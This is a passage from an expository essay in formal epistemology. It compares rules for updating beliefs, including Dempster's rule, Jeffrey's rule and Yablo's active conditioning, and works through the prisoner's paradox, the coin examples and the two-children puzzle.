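They suggest an asymmetrical alternative that conditions the old belief function on each set in the new evidence and averages the results by mass. When the prior is an ordinary probability distribution, this average is Wagner's formula, so it also gives {3,4} a probability of 1/2 in the die example. Wagner regards such extensions as purely formal because they don't explain when the conditional beliefs should stay fixed. Other generalizations avoid overlap by starting with a partition. Smets (2013), in *Jeffrey's rule of conditioning generalized to belief functions*, lets the new evidence put mass on unions of cells and requires the final beliefs about those unions to match it exactly. *Reasoning with random sets* (2024) describes a rule due to Spies that combines beliefs about the cells of a partition with conditional beliefs inside each cell.

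To condition on a set B with Dempster's rule, we combine the old mass function with one that puts all its mass on B. This gives

Pl(A | B) = Pl(A and B) / Pl(B).

Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A new approach to updating beliefs*, apply this to the prisoner who asks the jailer for a name. Each state is a pair that says who lives and whom the jailer names. The jailer has no choice if b or c lives, so each of those states has mass 1/3. If a lives, nothing determines whether he names b or c, so the remaining 1/3 is assigned to the set {a lives and he names b, a lives and he names c} without being split between its members.

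If the jailer names b, the state in which b lives is eliminated, along with its mass. The state in which c lives and the jailer names b keeps its 1/3. The undivided 1/3 moves entirely to the state in which a lives and the jailer names b. After rescaling, a lives with probability 1/2. The same steps give 1/2 if the jailer names c.

Dempster's rule again gives the naive result, even though the prisoner's state space already includes the jailer's answers. Fagin and Halpern explain that the rule gives the answer that would be right if the jailer named b whenever he truthfully could. He cannot also have the opposite habit of naming c whenever he truthfully can. Fagin and Halpern prefer to allow for every possible habit, which gives the interval from 0 to 1/2 described earlier. Dubois and Prade reply that such intervals are often too wide to be informative, and that conditioning by Dempster's rule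 is more useful. The extra precision is no advantage in this case, because it comes from an assumption about the jailer that the story does not support.

The *geometric rule* errs in the opposite direction, which shows how much depends on that assumption. It keeps only the mass already inside the conditioning set and divides Bel(A and B) by Bel(B). When the jailer names b, the rule discards the undivided mass, because half of that set lies outside "he names b". Only the state in which c lives remains, so a is certain to die. The same happens if the jailer names c, so the prisoner loses all hope whichever name he hears, whereas Dempster's rule makes him more hopeful in both cases.

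Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, call this kind of foreseeable shift a sure loss. They trace the prisoner's paradox to assumptions that are each plausible but cannot all be true. They argue that no automatic rule can resolve the paradox, because the model leaves out how the jailer chooses and each rule amounts to a different assumption about that choice.

Smets answers Bayesian critics of Dempster's rule by denying that there must be a probability distribution over everything, including the jailer's choice. On this view, degrees of belief need not be bounds on an unknown probability, so we should not read the prisoner's 1/2 as a claim about the jailer's habits. But the prisoner's belief that he will survive equals the plausibility that he will, both before he asks (1/3) and after either answer (1/2). If he is willing to bet at those figures, he is exposed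 to the same sure loss as the naive listener.

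## Weighing the ways in which the evidence may be true

Like the different propositions a person might learn, the ways in which a single proposition can be true may overlap. Suppose Al and Betty each toss a fair coin, and someone learns that at least one coin landed heads. Either coin landing heads would make this true, and both may have done so. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues that the right response depends on how probable each of these ways is after the person learns this, and that conditionalization wrongly fixes these probabilities in advance.

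A *truthmaker* of a statement is a state of affairs that would make it true. Krämer (2023) explains in *Grounds and Truthmakers* that a truthmaker must be wholly relevant to the statement. For example, Al's coin landing heads is a truthmaker of "Al's coin or Betty's landed heads", but Al's coin landing heads while it rains in Munich is not, because the rain is irrelevant to the statement.

Let A be the proposition that Al's coin landed heads, and B the proposition that Betty's did. By the laws of probability,

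P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Before the news, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) = 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4. The news raises P(A or B) to 1, so the probabilities on the right must change too. They could do so in infinitely many ways, such as to 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, or to 3/4, 3/4 and 1/2. Conditioning on "A or B" always gives the first set, because it divides the probability of every state that remains possible by 3/4. Yablo objects that the rule does this regardless of how the news arrived.

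### Seeing a sign, a coin, or two coins

In Yablo's cases, Al and Betty toss their coins side by side on a stage, and a woman in the audience can't tell whose coin is whose. In the first case, curtains close before either coin lands. By prior arrangement, a sign then appears if and only if at least one coin landed heads. When the sign appears, three equally likely outcomes remain, so her credence in two heads should be 1/3, as conditionalization requires.

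In the second case, the right-hand curtain closes while the coin behind it is still in the air, but she sees the left-hand coin land heads. That coin is equally likely to be Al's or Betty's. The probability that Al's coin landed heads in her sight is 1/2, and the probability that it landed heads out of her sight is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so her credence in A should be 3/4. The same is true of B, so her credence in two heads should be 3/4 + 3/4 − 1 = 1/2. We can reach this figure more quickly by noting that the right-hand coin is fair and she has not seen how it landed.

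In the third case, the left-hand curtain closes after this sighting and reopens on a coin that also shows heads, which may be the same coin or the other one. The probability of two heads is 1 if she has seen both coins and 1/2 if she has seen one coin twice. Suppose that after the second sighting she gives credence 1/2 to having seen both. Her credence in two heads should then be 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

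Yablo has her judge which coins she saw from their appearance and the time between the two views. But she must also consider that both views showed heads. Suppose she thought beforehand that the curtain was equally likely to reopen on either coin. Seeing heads twice has probability 1/2 if both views are of the same coin and 1/4 if they are of different coins, so her credence that she has seen both coins should fall from 1/2 to 1/3. Her credence in two heads should then be 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. It should be 3/4 only if she began with credence 2/3 that she would see the other coin.

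### Two children

Yablo compares the single sighting to a puzzle Martin Gardner published in 1959. Mr Smith has two children, and at least one is a boy. What is the probability that both are boys? Gardner answered 1/3 but later accepted that the puzzle doesn't give enough information. If each child is equally likely to be a boy or a girl, independently of the other, the answer is 1/3 when we choose a family at random from those with two children and at least one boy. It is 1/2 when we choose a family at random from all those with two children, then choose one of its children at random and find a boy.

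Yablo replies that it matters what "the other" means in a tempting argument for 1/2, which is that one child is a boy and the other is equally likely to be a boy or a girl. On the stage, "the other" might mean the coin on the right, which has a 1/2 chance of heads when the woman has seen only the left-hand coin. If she has seen only the sign, she could imagine setting aside a coin that landed heads, chosen at random if both did, and call the remaining coin "the other". That coin shows heads in only one of the three equally likely outcomes.

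When Mr Smith himself tells us about his children, the puzzle has the same structure as the die example. "At least one is a boy" and "at least one is a girl" are both true of families with one of each, which are half of all two-child families. Naive conditioning raises the probability that he has one of each from 1/2 to 2/3 whichever he says. If fathers with one of each mention the boy with probability q, the probability that Mr Smith has two boys, given that he mentions a boy, is 1 / (1 + 2q). This is 1/3 if such fathers always mention the boy and 1/2 if they toss a coin to decide.

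More detail can make naive conditioning go wrong again. Suppose we know that Mr Smith's family is among the two-child families with at least one boy, so the probability of two boys is 1/3. He then tells us he has a son born on a Tuesday. Of the 27 equally likely combinations of sex and weekday that include a boy born on a Tuesday, 13 have two boys, so naive conditioning gives 13/27, or about 0.48. It would give the same figure for any other day, so we could foresee the increase before he named one. The seven possible remarks overlap because two of them are true when a family has two boys born on different weekdays. If a father of two boys picks one of them at random and names his day, the probability should stay at 1/3.

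### Averaging over what one may have seen

Yablo proposes a rule called *active conditioning* for someone who isn't sure which fact she has observed. For each fact that the learning event may have presented to her, she takes her old credence in H conditional on the event having presented that fact. Her new credence in H is the average of these conditional credences, weighted by how likely she now thinks it is that the event presented each fact.

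These possibilities overlap, because someone who sees both coins land heads sees Al's land heads and sees Betty's land heads. In the third case, the woman has credence 3/4 that she saw Al's coin and 3/4 that she saw Betty's. If she used these credences as weights, they would sum to 3/2.

To restore a partition, Yablo first lists everything that the event could have presented. It may have presented heads on Al's coin, on Betty's, or on both. The sign presents something weaker, that at least one coin landed heads. An event that presents one item on this list also presents every item that follows from it, so seeing both coins land heads presents all four. We then classify each case by the strongest item presented. If we assume that an event which presents two items also presents their conjunction, every case has exactly one strongest item, so the classes do not overlap. We took the same step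 earlier when we moved from the propositions a person might learn to propositions about what her total evidence is.

If S(m) is the proposition that m is the strongest thing presented, the rule is

new P(H) = the sum over all m of new P(S(m)) × old P(H | S(m)).

The first column of figures below gives the old credence in two heads conditional on each S(m). The other columns give the weights in the three cases.

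| Strongest thing presented | Old credence in two heads | Sign | One sighting | Two sightings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads on at least one coin | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Heads on Al's coin | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Heads on Betty's coin | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Heads on both coins | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| New credence in two heads | | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

This has the form of Jeffrey's rule, with the propositions S(m) as cells. These cells concern what the person saw, whereas the cells in Jeffrey's cloth example concern the cloth's actual colour. Yablo has a good reason for the change, since a person must have the weights before she can apply the rule. The woman sees a coin that is equally likely to be Al's or Betty's, and she has to calculate the 3/4 probability of heads on Al's coin from that, because nothing she sees looks 3/4 likely.

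The old conditional credences also depend on the selection mechanism. The figure of 1/2 for a single coin assumes that the curtain would have hidden the other coin however it landed. If a stagehand hides a coin only when it lands tails, seeing heads on just one coin shows that the other landed tails, and the figure is 0. Active conditioning therefore still requires the woman to know something about how her evidence reached her.

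### Estimating the chance of the experience

Yablo acknowledges drawing on a rule for uncertain learning that Konek proposes in *The Art of Learning*. After an experience, a person estimates, for each state, the chance that she would have that very experience in that state. She then multiplies her old credence in each state by this estimate and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. She need not have had any credence about the experience beforehand. She also doesn't have to describe it, since she can refer to it as "that experience". Konek asks only that people update as if they had gone through these steps.

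For the single sighting, the chance of seeing the left-hand coin land heads is 1 if both coins landed heads, 1/2 if only one did, and 0 if neither did. Each of the four outcomes had probability 1/4, so the probability of two heads is

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8) = 1/2.

For two sightings, let d be the chance that the curtain reopens on the other coin. If both coins landed heads, the woman is certain to see heads twice. If only one did, her chance of seeing heads twice is (1 − d)/2, because she has to see that coin first and then see it again. Once she has seen heads twice, the probability that both coins landed heads is therefore 1 / (2 − d), which is 2/3 when d is 1/2 and 3/4 when d is 2/3. These are the figures we found earlier, but Konek's rule does not require the woman to remember a separate correction for having seen heads twice.

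Konek designed the rule partly to meet the objection to Jeffrey's rule that Weisberg raised and the case of the trick light illustrated. A man whose left arm tingles might fear a heart attack. Learning that he has been leaning on his elbow for an hour should then reassure him, although it had no bearing on his heart before the tingling. Konek's rule allows for this because the man estimates the chance of the tingling separately for states in which he has been leaning on his elbow and states in which he has not. The rule agrees with Jeffrey's only if the estimated chances satisfy Grünwald and Halpern's generalized version of CAR.

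Konek's rule can also correct a first impression. In one example, a woman has credence 0.001 that she has HIV, then reads a printed test result and becomes certain that it is positive. If she could not have misread it, her credence that she has HIV should rise to about 0.019. But she is nervous, and she thinks that if the result was negative, there was a 1 per cent chance of having the same experience. Her credence that the test was positive should then be only about 0.84, and her credence that she has HIV about 0.016. Active conditioning takes the weights as given, and Yablo accepts that no algorithm will supply them. Konek's rule lets her calculate them, though she must still estimate the chances of having her experience given each result.

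### Does the full report give the same answer?

A Bayesian can reply that the woman who sees a coin land heads learns that the left-hand coin landed heads, which is more than "A or B". There were eight equally likely cases, since each of the four outcomes could occur with Al's coin on the left or on the right. The left-hand coin lands heads in four of them, and both coins land heads in two of those four. Conditioning on what she saw therefore gives a probability of 1/2 that both coins landed heads, as active conditioning does. The example shows only that she should not condition on something weaker than her total evidence.

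Yablo anticipates this reply and answers it mainly in footnotes. One answer is that, afterwards, people can nearly always invent a description of the circumstances that yields the credence they want, but this does not help them decide what to believe. A full description might have to include how trustworthy the explanations at the theatre seemed and how many seconds passed between the two views. Some of these details may affect the woman without her noticing. She would also need to have known in advance how such a complicated proposition bore on the coins.

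This answer is unconvincing for the single sighting. "The left-hand coin landed heads" is a short proposition, its bearing on the other coin is obvious, and Yablo's own calculation uses the same information. The answer is more persuasive for two sightings, if the woman's sense that she saw two different coins comes from some detail of their appearance that she can't describe. Jeffrey raised the same difficulty about seeing cloth by candlelight. Even then, she could use Konek's rule, which lets her refer to the experience without describing it.

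Yablo also argues that the requirement to use one's total evidence is almost impossible to satisfy. Suppose the woman hears a dog bark, which is irrelevant to some hypothesis H. She can infer "a dog barked or H", which supports H, and "a dog barked or not H", which counts against it. Yablo concludes that even good evidence will always omit something relevant. But someone who conditions on everything she has learned conditions on both of these propositions, and their effects cancel out because together they are equivalent to "a dog barked". The argument is a problem only for someone who assesses each consequence of her evidence separately.

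Another possible defence restricts conditionalization to *inert* evidence, which gives no hint about how it is true. Yablo objects that this is circular, because we would have to know the correct new credences in the truthmakers before we could tell whether the evidence was inert. CAR provides a non-circular test. The sign has probability 1 in every state with at least one head, so the woman can condition on "A or B" when she sees it. The sighting has probability 1 if both coins landed heads and 1/2 if only one did, so CAR fails and she cannot. She can make both comparisons without knowing what her new credences should be.

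Active conditioning seems most useful to someone who can judge what she probably saw but cannot describe the experience well enough to condition on it. If she could, ordinary conditioning would be enough.

### A sprained ankle

Yablo also makes the stronger claim that sentences true in exactly the same states can differ as evidence. In an example Yablo credits to Krämer, a doctor examines your ankle and tells you, "It is sprained, or sprained and broken." This is true in the same states as "It is sprained", because every ankle that is sprained and broken is sprained. Suppose your credence in a break was 1/2, independently of a sprain. Conditioning on the content of either sentence leaves it at 1/2. Yet the longer sentence seems to make a break more likely. If the doctor had instead said "sprained, or sprained and contused", a contusion (a bruise) would have seemed more likely.

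Yablo explains the difference by the truthmakers. "It is sprained" has only the sprain as a truthmaker, while the longer sentence also has the sprain together with the break. Let k be your credence that the doctor's statement presents only the sprain. By active conditioning, your credence in a break should be

k × 1/2 + (1 − k) × 1 = 1 − k/2,

which is 3/4 if k is 1/2. It stays at 1/2 only if you are certain that the statement does not present the break.

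The alternative explanation is that the doctor's choice of words is evidence. Suppose doctors say "sprained, or sprained and broken" to 60 per cent of patients who have a sprain and a break, and to 20 per cent of those who have only a sprain. The words are three times as likely if there is a break, so your credence in a break should rise to 3/4. On this account, the two sentences have the same content, but a doctor saying one is a different event from a doctor saying the other.

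Yablo considers a related reply, that the longer sentence conveys by implication that the ankle might be both sprained and broken. Yablo argues that this cannot raise your credence in a break, because you already knew it. This is right about the implied content, but it does not affect the alternative explanation, because that relies on how often doctors use the words. In a footnote, Yablo concedes that a Bayesian could include the exact words and manner of delivery in the evidence, but objects that you would have to know for certain which hearing event had occurred, and how probable each hypothesis was given that event. Yablo also calls the approach a backward step, towards treating appearances as evidence. But you don't need to describe every detail of the doctor's voice. A rough idea of when doctors mention fractures is enough for the words to make a break more likely, and without that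 idea it would be hard to judge k.

Yablo thinks the longer sentence always supports a break unless something in the context prevents it, because infinitely many values of k favour a break and only one is neutral. But counting the possible values does not tell us which are reasonable. Yablo accepts that the doctor's statement would not be evidence of a break if the doctor had observed a sprain and then picked the second half of the sentence at random from a long list.

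The cautious answer can even be evidence against a break. Suppose a doctor recognizes 80 per cent of breaks on an X-ray and tells those patients they have one, but gives the cautious answer to patients whose breaks she misses and to everyone with a sprain. If breaks and sprains are equally common, the probability of a break after the cautious answer is 0.2 / (0.2 + 1) = 1/6. Active conditioning can allow for this if your credence in a break, given that the statement presents only the sprain, is less than 1/2. To set that credence, you again need to know the doctor's habits.

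Yablo gives three ways to report on the coins, all true in the same states. "It is not the case that neither landed heads" suits someone who saw only the sign, "a certain coin landed heads" suits someone who saw one coin, and "a certain number of coins landed heads" suits someone who had two sightings. Yablo suggests that we have these choices so that listeners can tell what a speaker observed. This seems right, and it explains why a listener should treat the wording as part of the report.

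People respond to differences like these. In 2004 Craig Fox and Jonathan Levav gave people two versions of the Mr Smith puzzle. When Mr Smith said that at least one of his children was a boy, and the question was about "the other child", 85 per cent answered 1/2. When he said that they were not both girls, and the question was whether both were boys, 39 per cent did. The questions differed as well as the statements, so these results do not show how much the statements alone mattered.

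Krämer defends a similar view about full belief, which does not come in degrees. In one example, the matches in an endless row cannot affect one another, and each is in ideal conditions for lighting. Matt learns that someone has struck them all, but that every match from the second onwards was wet and failed to light. He should conclude that the first one lit. He might instead learn that someone has struck them all, but that either every match from the first onwards or every match from the second onwards was wet and failed to light. This evidence is true in the same states as the first, but Krämer thinks that Matt may then reasonably leave open whether the first match lit.

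Krämer anticipates the objection that the difference lies only in what the wording suggests, and replies that a theory of belief revision does not have to analyse ordinary talk about information. It needs to label occasions for changing one's mind so that occasions with the same label call for the same change, and truthmakers can provide such labels. This is a fair defence of using truthmakers as labels. But propositions about the report could also serve as labels, and then sentences with the same content need not differ as evidence.

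### Infinitely many coins

Yablo posted the paper as a preprint in January 2026, and nobody seems to have published a reply yet. But philosophers were already debating whether equivalent propositions can differ as evidence. In a case from Builes's *A Paradox of Evidential Equivalence*, you and infinitely many other people each toss a fair coin without looking at the result. You learn that only finitely many coins landed heads. Builes argues that your credence in having tossed heads should fall to 0, much as if you held a ticket in a lottery with hardly any winners. Suppose you learn instead that only finitely many of the *other* people's coins landed heads. Their coins are independent of yours, so your credence should apparently stay at 1/2. Yet the two propositions are equivalent, because adding one coin cannot turn finitely many heads into infinitely many.

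Builes nevertheless wants to keep the principle that propositions you know to be equivalent support the same conclusions. Dorr, Hawthorne and Isaacs argue in *Solving a paradox of evidential equivalence* (2021) that if you should have any conditional credence in this case, it should be 1/2.

Yablo disagrees, using Alexander Pruss's dice version of the case. An angel tells infinitely many people that all but finitely many of them rolled a six. Yablo calculates that each person's credence in having rolled a six should rise from 1/6 to at least 1/2, but that it should stay at 1/6 for someone who learns only that almost everyone *else* rolled a six. The calculation assumes that a person should have credence of at least 1/2 that her die was among the sixes the angel saw. If the angel checked every die, this is the same as assuming credence of at least 1/2 that she rolled a six, so the rule's answer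 is already among its inputs.

These examples also involve evidence whose prior probability is zero, so the usual formula for conditional probability does not apply. Builes points out that under the formula, conditioning on equivalent propositions always has the same effect when the evidence has positive probability. Builes is unsure whether there are any intuitive counterexamples in such cases. The sprained ankle would be a counterexample if the doctor's choice of words told you nothing about the ankle beyond their content.

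In *The Content of Legal Evidence*, Timothy Williamson (2025) argues for treating evidence as coarse-grained, so that differences in wording alone do not change its content. One reason is that people have to pass evidence on through memory and testimony, and another is that legal evidence has to be public. Williamson allows that some cases favour finer distinctions, such as when a person does not realize that two names refer to the same thing. A court can accept the coarse-grained view and still attend to a witness's exact words by treating her choice of them as further evidence.
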